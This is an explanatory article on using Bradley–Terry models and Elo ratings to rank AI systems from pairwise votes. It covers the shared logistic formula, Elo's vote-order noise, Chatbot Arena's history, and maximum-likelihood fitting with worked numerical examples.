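# Bradley–Terry Models and Elo Ratings for Ranking AI Outputs: Uncertainty Estimates and Model Diagnostics

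## Ranking AI systems from pairwise votes

Pairwise ranking orders AI systems using votes in which a judge, either a person or a language model, compares two systems' outputs for the same prompt and records which is better. The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo rating system are the two usual ways of turning thousands of such votes into one number per system. Both use the same formula for the probability that one system beats another, but they compute the ratings differently. Elo adjusts ratings by a few points after every vote, as it does for chess players after every game. A Bradley–Terry analysis uses all the votes together to find the scores that make those votes most probable. This is an ordinary statistical fit, so it comes with standard errors and tests of fit. Calculating a margin of error for Elo ratings takes extra work.

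### Why judges compare outputs in pairs

Unlike a multiple-choice benchmark, a request for a cover letter has no answer key. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post in which university researchers announced their public voting site, points out that it is hard to write a program that grades open-ended answers.

People also struggle to give absolute marks. In the DARPA translation evaluations of the 1990s, judges marked each translation from 1 to 5. A 3 for adequacy meant "much meaning", a definition that *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) calls vague, and one judge could easily give a 3 where another gave a 4. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues had the same problem with the tens of thousands of anonymous visitors to their voting site, described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). They saw no way to make so many people apply one grading rubric consistently,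 so they asked only which of two answers was better.

A vote carries less information than a score because it shows that one output beat another, but not whether either was good. This is one reason the site also has a "both are bad" button. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs for 10 systems to 26,335 for 230.

The raw data are a long list with one row per vote: first system, second system, outcome. Some collections add the prompt or the judge. Counting the rows for each pair gives a table of win rates. Here is an invented one for three systems, with 100 votes for each pair and no ties:

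| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 64% | 76% |
| B wins | 36% | – | 64% |
| C wins | 24% | 36% | – |

Ranking the systems by the average of each row puts A first at 70%, then B at 50% and C at 30%. When some pairs meet more often than others, a system's overall win rate also depends on which opponents it faced, and a usable method has to account for this. Suppose B meets A 100 times and C 900 times, with the same win rates as before. B now wins 612 of 1,000 votes, which raises its overall win rate from 50% to 61% though its outputs are no better. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, objected that under the win ratios then in use, a system could rank highly through the luck of meeting weak opponents. Uneven pairing is normal in practice. In the voting site's first week,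 LMSYS paired systems by a guess at their ranking, then switched to random pairs, then added a new system near the end.

### The formula that both methods share

Each system i gets a score θᵢ, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two systems with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. As the gap widens, the higher-scoring system's chance climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve, the logistic function. The scores are in units of log-odds, so the odds that system i beats system j (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are exp(θᵢ − θⱼ). Many papers write the same model with positive strengths πᵢ = exp(θᵢ), which makes the chance of a win πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

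The Bradley–Terry formula follows from assuming that odds multiply along a chain, so that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. In the table above, A has odds of 64 to 36 over B, or 1.78, and B has the same odds over C. The product is 3.16, which is a win rate of 76%, as in the table. If this rule holds for every trio of systems, the log-odds must be a difference between two strengths, because logarithms turn the products into sums. I. J. Good gave this argument in 1955, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) presents it alongside more than a dozen other derivations. The rule also lets the model predict the result for a pair that no judge has compared, though real votes may not obey it.

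### The Elo scale

Leaderboards seldom print log-odds. They use the scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

Because 10 is exp(2.303), the two formulas agree when R = constant + (400 / ln 10) × θ. One unit of log-odds is therefore about 173.7 points. Some common leads convert as follows:

| Lead in points | Lead in log-odds | Chance that the leader wins a vote |
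|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 51.4% |
| 100 | 0.576 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 1.151 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 2.303 | 90.9% |

A 10-point lead, which may well separate neighbours near the top of a leaderboard, means winning about 103 of every 200 votes. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) quotes scores of 1,224 for GPT-3.5 and 1,314 for a version of GPT-4, from a leaderboard based on 3.9 million comparisons. Under the Elo formula, GPT-3.5 should still win about 37% of the votes between them despite the 90-point gap.

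Readers who convert scores to ratings themselves need to know which logarithm the scores use. Some sources write "400 × score", which is correct if the score is a base-10 logarithm. A natural-log score needs a multiplier of 400 / ln 10, or about 174. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, correctly uses both. It calculates ratings as 400 × log₁₀(strength) + 1500 and multiplies its standard errors, which are in natural-log units, by 400 / ln 10. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives the natural-exponent formula next to "scale * β + initial rating", with the word "scale" in place of a number. A reader who uses 400 there makes every gap 2.3 times too large, so a true lead of 100 points, a 64% expected win rate, looks like a lead of 230 points, a 79% expected win rate.

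The opposite error makes differences look smaller than they are. A conversion table in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) gives a 400-point lead a win probability of 73%, because the calculation divides the gap by 400 and then uses the natural exponent instead of base 10. That is correct for natural log-odds scores multiplied by 400. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means a win probability of 91%, and a lead of about 174 points means 73%.

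### Why one score has to be fixed

Adding 500 points to every system's rating changes no prediction, because the formula contains only differences. The votes therefore don't determine the overall level, and whoever fits the model has to choose it. The two common choices are to make the log-odds scores sum to zero or to set one reference system's score to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Published leaderboards then add a round number. The average is 1000 in *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artifacts that AI systems built, and the added constant is 1500 in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026).

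A rating of 1,300 on one leaderboard is not comparable to a rating of 1,300 on another. Using the same anchor would not fully fix this, because the opponents, prompts and judges also differ. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits separate scores for each judge and each set of contestants, and warns that equal scores from two fits do not mean equal preferences. A system's rating can also fall from one month to the next just because the operators moved the anchor, so its lead over a named rival is safer to track.

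### Origins

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each item makes a noisy impression on a judge, who picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the noise is normally distributed, the resulting model is very close to the one above, and if it follows an extreme-value distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two versions usually produce very similar fits, so the choice between them rarely matters in practice.

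The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1929 to rate chess players in tournaments. It attracted little notice, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry derived it independently in 1952. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, built his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The World Chess Federation followed in 1970. Elo used the normal curve, but the base-10 logistic curve became common later. His method was simple enough that players could work out their next rating with a pocket calculator.

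### From translation contests to Arena

Machine translation researchers ranked systems by comparing their outputs well before chatbots were ranked this way. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), an annual contest, moved to comparing outputs in 2007. Its judges typically ranked five translations of a sentence at once, and the organisers split each ranking into ten pairwise judgements. Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2014), in *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, reported 328,830 judgements obtained this way. They tried three ranking methods and kept the one that best predicted judgements held back from the fit.

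The winner was TrueSkill, which Microsoft had developed to match players on Xbox Live. Like Elo, it updates after each result, but it keeps two numbers for each system, an estimate of skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. An upset moves the estimate more than an expected result does, and the estimate moves less when it is already fairly certain. Sakaguchi and colleagues adapted TrueSkill to translation and removed the feature that gives recent matches more weight, because a contest entry, unlike a player, does not improve between matches. They also used the uncertainty to pick close pairs for judging and found that they needed far fewer judgements.

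By the next contest, TrueSkill was the only method in use. *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) reports 542,732 judgements, but these came from about 29,000 rankings, because the organisers had merged near-identical translations and credited each result to every system in the group. Each ranking therefore produced nearly nineteen judgements on average. An analysis that treats these judgements as independent votes will make the ranking of systems look more certain than it is.

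According to *Attaining the Unattainable* (2018), WMT replaced pairwise ranking with direct scoring of each translation starting in 2017. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* attributes the switch to the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of systems.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) applied the method to chatbots in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Contractors talked to two of Anthropic's models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. To keep position and speed from identifying a model, the researchers shuffled the left and right positions and slowed the faster model to match the other. From about 6,000 comparisons they built a table of win rates and fitted what they called Elo scores. The scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then barely moved at 52 billion.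 Ratings reflect only the differences that judges can perceive, and the researchers attributed the plateau to the judges. They doubted that contractors with brief instructions and a reason to hurry could tell the two largest models apart.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) estimates scores and their errors from win counts by maximum likelihood, converting log-odds to points with a factor of about 174. Anthropic's "Elo scores" were therefore Bradley–Terry scores on the Elo scale, with no vote-by-vote updating. In AI papers, "Elo" often refers only to the scale, and only the methods section shows how the scores were computed.

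LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena, later LMArena, in April 2023. Its announcement in early May cited the Anthropic work, but the site did use Elo's updating rule. Visitors typed any prompt, read two anonymous answers and voted, and the site then revealed the systems' names. The first table ranked nine systems, without margins of error, on 4,700 votes, an average of about 130 per pair. Vicuna-13B was first at 1,169 and StableLM last at 858. In December 2023 Arena replaced the updating rule with a Bradley–Terry fit.

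### Two questions to ask of any ranking

Scores estimated from votes have sampling error. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the best estimate of its lead is 100 Elo points, but a 95% interval runs from roughly 30 to 175. With 6,400 wins in 10,000 votes, the interval narrows to about 93 to 107. More votes reduce this error, provided they are independent.

Whether the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes is a separate question, because more votes cannot correct a model with the wrong form. A set of 230 systems has 26,335 win rates, one for each pair, and the model has to reproduce them from 229 free scores. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results.

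"Calibrated" has two meanings in this setting. Win probabilities are calibrated when they match observed win rates, so that a system with a predicted 64% chance of winning wins about 64% of the time. LMSYS checked this kind of calibration in 2023 by comparing a table of observed win rates with a table of Elo predictions, and judged the match fairly good. For 95% intervals, calibration means that they contain the true value 95% of the time, a property statisticians call coverage.

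A model can give excellent win probabilities and still have intervals that are far too narrow, as can happen when many rows come from one person's ranking. Its intervals can also be valid when some of its predictions are poor. Chiang and colleagues point out that, with a suitable formula for the standard errors, large-sample intervals stay valid even when the logistic curve is wrong. Those intervals cover the scores that come closest to describing the votes, but even those scores may predict particular pairs badly.

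## How Elo updates ratings one vote at a time

Elo starts every system at the same rating, often 1000, and changes two ratings after each vote. For a vote between A and B, the formula from the previous section gives E, the probability that A wins. The outcome S is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The update is then:

R_A ← R_A + K(S − E)

R_B ← R_B − K(S − E)

B loses as many points as A gains, and neither rating can move by more than K points per vote. With K = 32, the winner between two equally rated systems gains 16 points. If A leads by 400 points, E is 0.91, so A gains only 2.9 points if it wins and drops 29.1 if it loses. If A wins 91% of such votes, these gains and losses cancel on average. If A wins less often, the lead tends to shrink.

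Chess has traditionally used K = 16 for experienced players and K = 32 for novices. A leaderboard can choose a much smaller value, such as K = 4, so that each vote moves the ratings less.

### A gradient step on the Bradley–Terry likelihood

The Elo update looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from the Bradley–Terry model. Let p be the model's probability that A wins, computed from the log-odds scores θ_A and θ_B. The logarithm of the likelihood of a single vote is:

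ℓ = S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)

The slope of p with respect to θ_A is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the slope of ℓ is therefore

[S/p − (1 − S)/(1 − p)] × p(1 − p) = S − p.

The slope with respect to θ_B is the same but with the opposite sign. A small step uphill on the likelihood, with step size η, therefore adds η(S − p) to θ_A and subtracts the same amount from θ_B. On the Elo scale, where one unit of log-odds is 173.7 points, this is the Elo update with K = 173.7 × η. K = 32 corresponds to η ≈ 0.18, and K = 4 to η ≈ 0.023.

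Elo is therefore stochastic gradient ascent with a fixed step size (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024, *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*). It is stochastic because each step uses the slope from one vote, whereas a maximum-likelihood fit uses the sum of the slopes from all votes. According to *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026), Elo matches gradient ascent exactly only for the logistic curve. With the normal curve that Arpad Elo first used, the gradient contains an extra factor that the Elo update leaves out, so the update only approximates a gradient step.

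### Why the order of the votes matters

Suppose A and B both start at 1000 and K is 32. A wins the first vote and moves to 1016, while B drops to 984. A's expected outcome in the next vote is 0.546, so when B wins it, A loses 32 × 0.546 = 17.5 points. A ends at 998.5 and B at 1001.5. If B wins first and A second, the final ratings swap. The record is 1–1 in both cases, so a maximum-likelihood fit gives the two systems equal scores.

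A three-point difference hardly matters, but the effect can be much larger in a long record. Suppose A and B split 1,000 votes evenly, and A happens to win eight of the last ten. At K = 32, A finishes about 130 points ahead, which implies a 68% chance of winning the next vote. At K = 4, the lead is about 23 points.

Replaying real votes in reverse order also changed the ratings substantially in a demonstration from Arena's own notebook, which bryanyzhu describes in the blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*.

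### Why the noise never dies out

More votes do not cure this problem as long as K stays fixed. The two-system case shows why. Let D be the gap R_A − R_B, and let s stand for 173.7. One vote changes both ratings, so the gap becomes

D + 2K(S − p).

For two equal systems the true gap is zero and S is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Near zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, p ≈ 1/2 + D/(4s). Substituting this gives

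new D ≈ (1 − K/(2s)) × D + 2K(S − 1/2).

The first term pulls the gap back towards zero by a fixed fraction, 9.2% at K = 32. The second term adds a random jolt of plus or minus K points. The pull is weak when the gap is small, and the jolts do not get smaller over time, so the gap never settles. It keeps wandering, with a spread at which the pull and the jolts balance. At that point the variance V of the gap is the same before and after a vote:

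V = (1 − K/(2s))² × V + K²

Solving for V gives Ks / (1 − K/(4s)), so the standard deviation is slightly more than √(Ks). The number of votes does not appear in the formula.

Each new vote also multiplies the influence of every earlier vote by the fraction 1 − K/(2s). At K = 32, a vote loses half its influence after about seven more votes, so a rating based on a million votes effectively depends on only the last few dozen.

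| K | Votes until a vote's influence halves | Lasting standard deviation of the gap | Votes that give a maximum-likelihood fit the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241 | 13 points | 694 |
| 4 | 60 | 26 points | 173 |
| 16 | 15 | 53 points | 42 |
| 32 | 7 | 76 points | 21 |

For comparison, a maximum-likelihood fit to 1,000 votes between equal systems has a standard error of 2/√1000 = 0.063 in log-odds, or about 11 points. With 100,000 votes the standard error falls to about 1 point, while Elo at K = 4 still has a standard deviation of 26 points. At K = 32, two identical systems will be more than 76 points apart about a third of the time. A reader of the leaderboard would then conclude that one wins at least 61% of the votes between them.

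The same result holds approximately for larger groups. Szczecinski uses a variance of about Ks/2 for each rating, which again makes the standard deviation of the gap between two ratings about √(Ks). He simulated 30 players with random pairings. At K = 60, the formula predicted a variance of 5,220 and the simulation gave about 5,807. When K varied around an average of 20, the formula predicted 1,740 and the simulation gave 1,762.

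His rule of thumb is to call one player better only if the gap exceeds √(Ks), which gives about 84% confidence. At K = 20 that is 59 points (his worked example gives 90 because of an arithmetic error). Players ranked next to each other in the top 20 of the World Chess Federation's March 2026 list were less than 20 points apart. Gaps that small exceed the threshold only if K is about 2 or less.

Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, proved the general version without the straight-line approximation. For any number of players with constant skills and a fixed K, the distribution of the ratings converges to a single equilibrium, but the ratings themselves keep changing. When K is small, the upper bound on their average error is proportional to √K, so dividing K by four halves the bound.

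Their paper also illustrates a known bias. At equilibrium, Elo's average predicted win rate is correct, but its average ratings overstate the stronger player's lead. This happens because the win-rate curve flattens as the rating gap grows. When A is ahead, overestimating the gap raises A's predicted win rate by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so the average gap has to be larger than the true one for the average prediction to be correct. Cortez and Tossounian used a K equivalent to about 350 points to make the bias visible in a plot, so it is small at the values that leaderboards use.

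Noise also makes individual predictions too confident, because a large lead is more likely to be partly luck. In Szczecinski's simulation, rating gaps predicted outcomes best after he divided them by 1.13 when K averaged 20 and by 1.45 when K was 60. A 100-point lead at K = 60 was worth about 69 points, which means a 60% chance of winning instead of 64%. The right correction depends on how widely the players' true skills differ, so these factors do not carry over directly to a leaderboard of AI systems.

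### Vote order and K in language model rankings

Researchers were already using Elo for language models when *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the results depended on vote order and K. The paper appeared in November 2023, a month before Arena stopped using the updating rule.

They first simulated 1,000 votes between two systems, A and B, with A's true chance of winning set at 51%, 55% or 60%. Both systems started with a rating of 1400. They then shuffled the same votes into 1 to 10,000 different orders, recalculated the ratings for each order and averaged them. They also varied K from 1 to 64.

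At a 60% win rate, processing the votes in a single order gave stable ratings. Near 50%, the two systems' ratings repeatedly crossed, and a single order could rank the weaker system first, especially at high K. Ratings averaged over multiple orders stopped changing much after about 100 orders.

The noise formula explains this pattern. A 60% win rate corresponds to a true lead of 70 points, and a 51% win rate to a lead of 7. At K = 16, the standard deviation is 53 points, so one pass through the votes should put the wrong system on top about 9% of the time at a 60% win rate and 45% of the time at 51%.

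Averaging ratings over different vote orders doesn't correct sampling error in the votes. If A's true win rate is 51%, A loses more than half of 1,000 votes about a quarter of the time, and every shuffle of those votes has the same misleading total.

The researchers also simulated three systems, A, B and C, in which A and C never met. In one scenario, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. At K = 1, the ratings averaged over 100 match orders were 1496 for A, 1343 for B and 1361 for C, which wrongly ranked C above B. At K = 16, the ranking was correct, with B at 1341 and C at 1333.

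This error came from K being too small, as *Elo Uncovered* itself suggests, although the paper presents it as evidence that Elo does not guarantee transitivity. The simulated preferences were perfectly transitive. B's rating falls quickly because it keeps losing to A. C's rating should fall too, but C meets only B, so its rating adjusts more slowly. The straight-line approximation used above puts B about 13 points below C after 1,000 votes per pair at K = 1, even without random noise.

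Szczecinski's formula for convergence time gives a similar result. The effect of the starting ratings fades over about 4s/K games per player, and he suggests waiting two or three times that long. At K = 1 this means 1,400 to 2,100 games, more than the 1,000 C had played. At K = 16, about 90 to 130 games are enough. A smaller K reduces the lasting noise but makes the starting ratings matter for longer.

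Boubdir and colleagues repeated the test with human votes on 400 prompts, leaving out ties. One version of Google's Flan-T5 model beat a smaller version 64% to 36%, and the ratings barely depended on K or vote order. Two versions of the Dolly model split the votes 51% to 49%, and their ratings were volatile with a single vote order but stabilised with 100 orders and a fairly small K. The stable ranking still did not show which Dolly model was better, because even with 400 votes a 51% win rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

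The paper recommends at least 100 shuffled orders, a small K for closely matched systems and a larger one when the differences are obvious.

### Reducing the noise and measuring it

Lowering K as votes accumulate reduces the random fluctuations in the ratings. For two nearly equal systems, setting K = 2s/n at the nth vote, or about 347/n, gives every vote the same weight. In the straight-line approximation, the rating gap then equals the estimate from the overall win rate, and its error after 1,000 votes is 11 points, the same as for the maximum-likelihood fit. The earliest steps are far too large for the approximation, so a practical schedule has to start with a lower K. LMSYS notes that US chess similarly lowers K as a player completes more games. Lowering K improves the ratings but does not produce a margin of error.

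Another option is to keep K fixed and report each system's average rating over many votes, after discarding an initial period. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti proved that, in a version of Elo that caps the ratings, these averages come close to the true strengths. If K suits the number of votes, their error bound matches known bounds for maximum likelihood up to a logarithmic factor. The bound is weaker when the pairings connect the systems poorly, as in the chain from A to B to C above. Some bias remains, though a smaller K reduces it.

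**Averaging over shuffled orders.** In the two-vote example, A finishes at 998.5 in one order and 1001.5 in the other, so the average is 1000. Arena published ratings averaged over 1,000 orders before it moved to a Bradley–Terry fit. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, call averaging a practical remedy that doesn't fix the underlying problem, although on 4,321 Arena votes the averaged ratings predicted outcomes almost as well as a maximum-likelihood fit.

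The spread across shuffles measures how much one run depends on vote order, with the votes held fixed. It gives little information about what would happen with new votes. In one simulation in *Elo Uncovered*, the top system had a rating of 1584.8 ± 3.1, where 3.1 is the standard error of the average over 100 orders. Averaging over 10,000 orders would reduce that to about 0.3, but the sampling error in the system's lead over the next one would still be about 13 points because the votes would be the same.

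*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a bootstrap for Elo that resamples the votes with replacement, recalculates the ratings from scratch, repeats this 1,000 times and reports the middle 95% of the results. This interval measures the uncertainty in the rating from a single run, including the noise from vote order. For two equal systems at K = 4, the interval for the rating gap is about ±52 points however many votes there are. The interval from a maximum-likelihood fit is about ±22 points with 1,000 votes and keeps narrowing as votes are added.

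Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, writes that Elo's basic weakness is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. His earlier Glicko system also gives each player a rating deviation (RD), the standard deviation of their estimated skill. A player's rating changes more after a result when their own RD is high, and less when their opponent's RD is high.

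The arithmetic is simplest when the opponent's rating is known exactly. Each game then adds E(1 − E)/s² to 1/RD², and the rating moves as it would under Elo with K equal to the new RD² divided by s. For a new player with an RD of 350 who plays only equally strong opponents, this gives:

| Games played | RD | K for the latest game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 247 | 350 |
| 10 | 105 | 63 |
| 100 | 35 | 7 |
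| 1,000 | 11 | 0.7 |

Glicko's K therefore shrinks automatically and separately for each player, so a new system's rating can rise quickly while the ratings of established systems hardly change.

Glicko also assumes that skill drifts over time. According to *glicko boost*, which describes a later variant, the original system increases the RD from its current value to √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350, where c sets the rate of drift. This growth stops the RD from falling to zero, which makes sense for a chess player who has not played for a year. For an AI system with fixed weights, c should be zero. The translation researchers made the equivalent change when they adapted TrueSkill.

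TrueSkill is similar but stores a variance and uses Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic one. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2021) shows that Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill are all simplified forms of the Kalman filter, a Bayesian calculation that updates an estimate and its uncertainty after each observation.

The RD and the TrueSkill variance describe the uncertainty about a system's skill given the results so far, if the assumed win curve and drift rate are right. Both methods also treat the errors in different players' ratings as independent. This avoids storing a number for every pair of players, which matters with millions of gamers but much less with 230 AI systems. Errors in two systems' ratings can be strongly correlated when the systems have met often or share opponents, so combining their RDs can misstate the uncertainty about the gap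 between their ratings.

### Where Elo is the right tool

A larger K discounts old games faster, which is useful when a player's skill changes. The rating of a teenager who has improved for two years should not still reflect losses from the first month. But most AI systems on a leaderboard do not change after release, though LMSYS warns that companies can alter a hosted system without notice. LMSYS responded by ranking dated versions of a system separately, which keeps each entry fixed.

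Elo also needs no central record, because two players can work out their new ratings from their old ratings and the result. This was important for chess clubs and still is for very large online games, but it helps little when one operator holds every vote, as Arena does.

The third advantage is a limit on Elo's prediction error that holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) derives it by treating Elo as a way to predict each vote before it arrives. The loss on a vote is −ln of the probability that the ratings gave to the actual result, so a 50% prediction always has a loss of 0.693. Regret is Elo's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed scores, chosen after seeing all the votes. If N systems receive T votes and all ratings stay within a fixed range, the average regret per vote is at most a constant times √(N/T).

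The proof needs only the convexity of the loss (it never curves downwards, so any local minimum is also a global minimum) and a limit on the size of each gradient. It makes no assumption about where the votes come from, so the bound holds when preferences form a cycle or when skills change.

The bound is loose for realistic numbers of votes. Tang and colleagues use ratings within five log-odds units of zero, which makes the constant about 21. For their Arena data, with 129 systems and about 1.5 million votes, the bound allows an average regret as high as 0.20. Elo's loss on those votes was about 0.66, only 0.03 lower than the loss from predicting even odds on every vote. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 580 million votes. The bound is mainly useful for showing that regret per vote goes to zero as votes accumulate.

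The guarantee also requires a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of votes so far. With a fixed K, the ratings stay noisy, which keeps adding to the prediction loss. For two equal systems, the added loss is about K/(8s) per vote, or 0.003 at K = 4 and 0.023 at K = 32. Elo's advantage over a coin flip on the Arena votes is only 0.03, so the added loss is small by comparison at K = 4 but would cancel most of the advantage at K = 32.

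Low regret means that Elo predicts votes nearly as well as the best fixed scores, but even those scores can predict poorly. For example, if system A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by the same margin, the best fixed scores are equal and predict 50% for every vote.

Predicting well also does not ensure a correct ranking. Tang and colleagues prove that Elo eventually finds the right order if a better system does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent and all pairs are equally likely to meet. If the first condition holds but some pairs meet more often than others, the order can be wrong even as K shrinks to zero and the number of votes grows without limit. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same votes gives the same wrong order, because Elo's scores approach the maximum-likelihood scores as K shrinks.

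## How the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to all votes at once

A Bradley–Terry fit finds the scores that maximize the likelihood of all the votes together, whereas an Elo update takes a small step to increase the likelihood of one vote. The fit has no K-factor, and the order of the votes does not affect the result.

The invented record below will serve as an example here and in later sections. Three systems met in 100 votes per pair, with no ties:

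| Pair | Wins for the first system | Wins for the second system |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 60 | 40 |
| B–C | 60 | 40 |
| A–C | 69 | 31 |

A won 129 of its 200 votes, B won 100 and C won 71.

### The likelihood of the whole record

If the votes are independent, the probability of the record is the product of the probabilities of the single votes, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Let w_ij be the number of times system i beat system j, and p_ij the model's probability that i beats j. The log-likelihood, with one term for each pair, is then

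ℓ = Σ [w_ij ln p_ij + w_ji ln(1 − p_ij)]

Any set of scores gives a value of ℓ. Here are four sets, each with B at zero and equal gaps on either side:

| Scores of A, B and C (log-odds) | Gap between neighbours in points | ℓ for the 300 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −207.9 |
| 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 35 | −199.3 |
| 0.402, 0, −0.402 | 70 | −196.5 |
| 0.6, 0, −0.6 | 104 | −199.0 |

The third row is the maximum-likelihood fit. The 300 votes are about 90,000 times as probable under this fit as under three equal scores, because exp(207.9 − 196.5) is roughly 90,000. The fit gives win rates of 59.9% for A over B, 59.9% for B over C and 69.1% for A over C.

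Each term of ℓ is concave in the gap between two scores, so the sum has a single peak and a search cannot get stuck at a lower one. LMSYS describes the fit as minimising binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a two-class classifier. This loss equals −ℓ.

### A logistic regression with +1 and −1 columns

The Bradley–Terry model needs no special software. Fang and colleagues point out that it is an ordinary logistic regression with an unusual set of predictors. The data table has one row per vote and one column per system. The row holds +1 for the system listed first, −1 for the system listed second and 0 for all the others:

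| Vote | A | B | C | Did the first system win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, A wins | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B against C, C wins | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| A against C, A wins | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A logistic regression multiplies each column by a coefficient, adds the products and converts the total into a probability with the logistic curve. For the top row, the total is θ_A − θ_B, so the coefficients are the Bradley–Terry scores.

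The regression should have no intercept, because an intercept would give a fixed advantage to whichever system comes first in the row. The analyst also has to fix the overall level of the scores, most simply by dropping one system's column, which sets that system's score to zero.

The table can be much shorter than the list of votes. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, uses one row per pair of systems and enters the two win counts as the outcome. This reduces the example from 300 rows to three. A leaderboard with 129 systems needs at most 8,256 rows, however many votes it has.

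### At the maximum, expected wins equal observed wins

As the previous section showed, the slope of one vote's log-likelihood is S − p, the outcome minus the predicted probability. Adding up these slopes over all of system i's votes gives

slope for i = W_i − Σ n_ij p_ij

where W_i is the number of votes that i won and n_ij is the number of votes between i and j. The sum runs over i's opponents and equals the number of wins that the model expects for i. At the peak every slope is zero, so each system's expected wins equal its observed wins. In the example, A's expected wins are 59.9 + 69.1 = 129.

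This condition makes the fit account for the strength of opponents. In the first section, B met A 100 times and C 900 times and won 612 votes, or 61%. The scores from the balanced record predict 36 wins over A and 576 over C, which also total 612, so B's score does not change.

The condition also means that, once the number of votes per pair is known, the fit uses only each system's total wins (Hamilton and colleagues list this property among the routes to the model). Suppose the 300 votes had come out differently:

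| Pair | Original record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 60–40 | 90–10 |
| B–C | 60–40 | 90–10 |
| A–C | 69–31 | 39–61 |

In the altered record, A beats B by a wide margin, B beats C by a wide margin, and C beats A. The totals are still 129, 100 and 71, so the fitted scores are still 0.402, 0 and −0.402, and the maximised log-likelihood is still −196.5. The scores fit the original record almost perfectly and the altered one very poorly, but an analyst can't tell this from the scores alone and has to compare the predictions with the results pair by pair.

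### Zermelo's iteration

The equations for expected and observed wins rarely have a solution that can be written as a formula, so software solves them by repeated approximation. Zermelo's method from 1929 is the simplest. In terms of the strengths π = exp(θ), the condition for system i is W_i = π_i × Σ n_ij/(π_i + π_j). Dividing both sides by the sum gives the update:

new π_i = W_i / Σ [n_ij / (π_i + π_j)]

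The procedure starts with every strength at 1, applies the update to each system, rescales the strengths so that their logarithms average zero, and repeats until they stop changing. On the first pass, A's denominator is 100/2 + 100/2 = 100, so its new strength is 1.29. B's is 1.00 and C's is 0.71. The later passes, converted to points, go as follows:

| Pass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 5 | −54 |
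| 2 | 63 | 4 | −66 |
| 3 | 67 | 2 | −69 |
| 4 | 69 | 1 | −70 |
| Limit | 70 | 0 | −70 |

Every pass raises the likelihood until it reaches its peak. The log-likelihood can be written as Σ W_i ln π_i − Σ n_ij ln(π_i + π_j), where the logarithm of a sum ties the systems' strengths together and makes the peak hard to find directly. Each pass replaces every −ln(π_i + π_j) with its tangent line at the current strengths. The tangent never lies above the curve, so the simplified function never exceeds the true log-likelihood and equals it at the current strengths. Raising the simplified function therefore raises the true one at least as much. The simplified function's peak is easy to find because each system's strength now appears in separate terms, and that peak is Zermelo's update. David Hunter presented the method this way in 2004, under the name minorisation–maximisation, or MM.

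Zermelo's iteration can be slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equations into another update:

new π_i = Σ [w_ij π_j / (π_i + π_j)] / Σ [w_ji / (π_i + π_j)]

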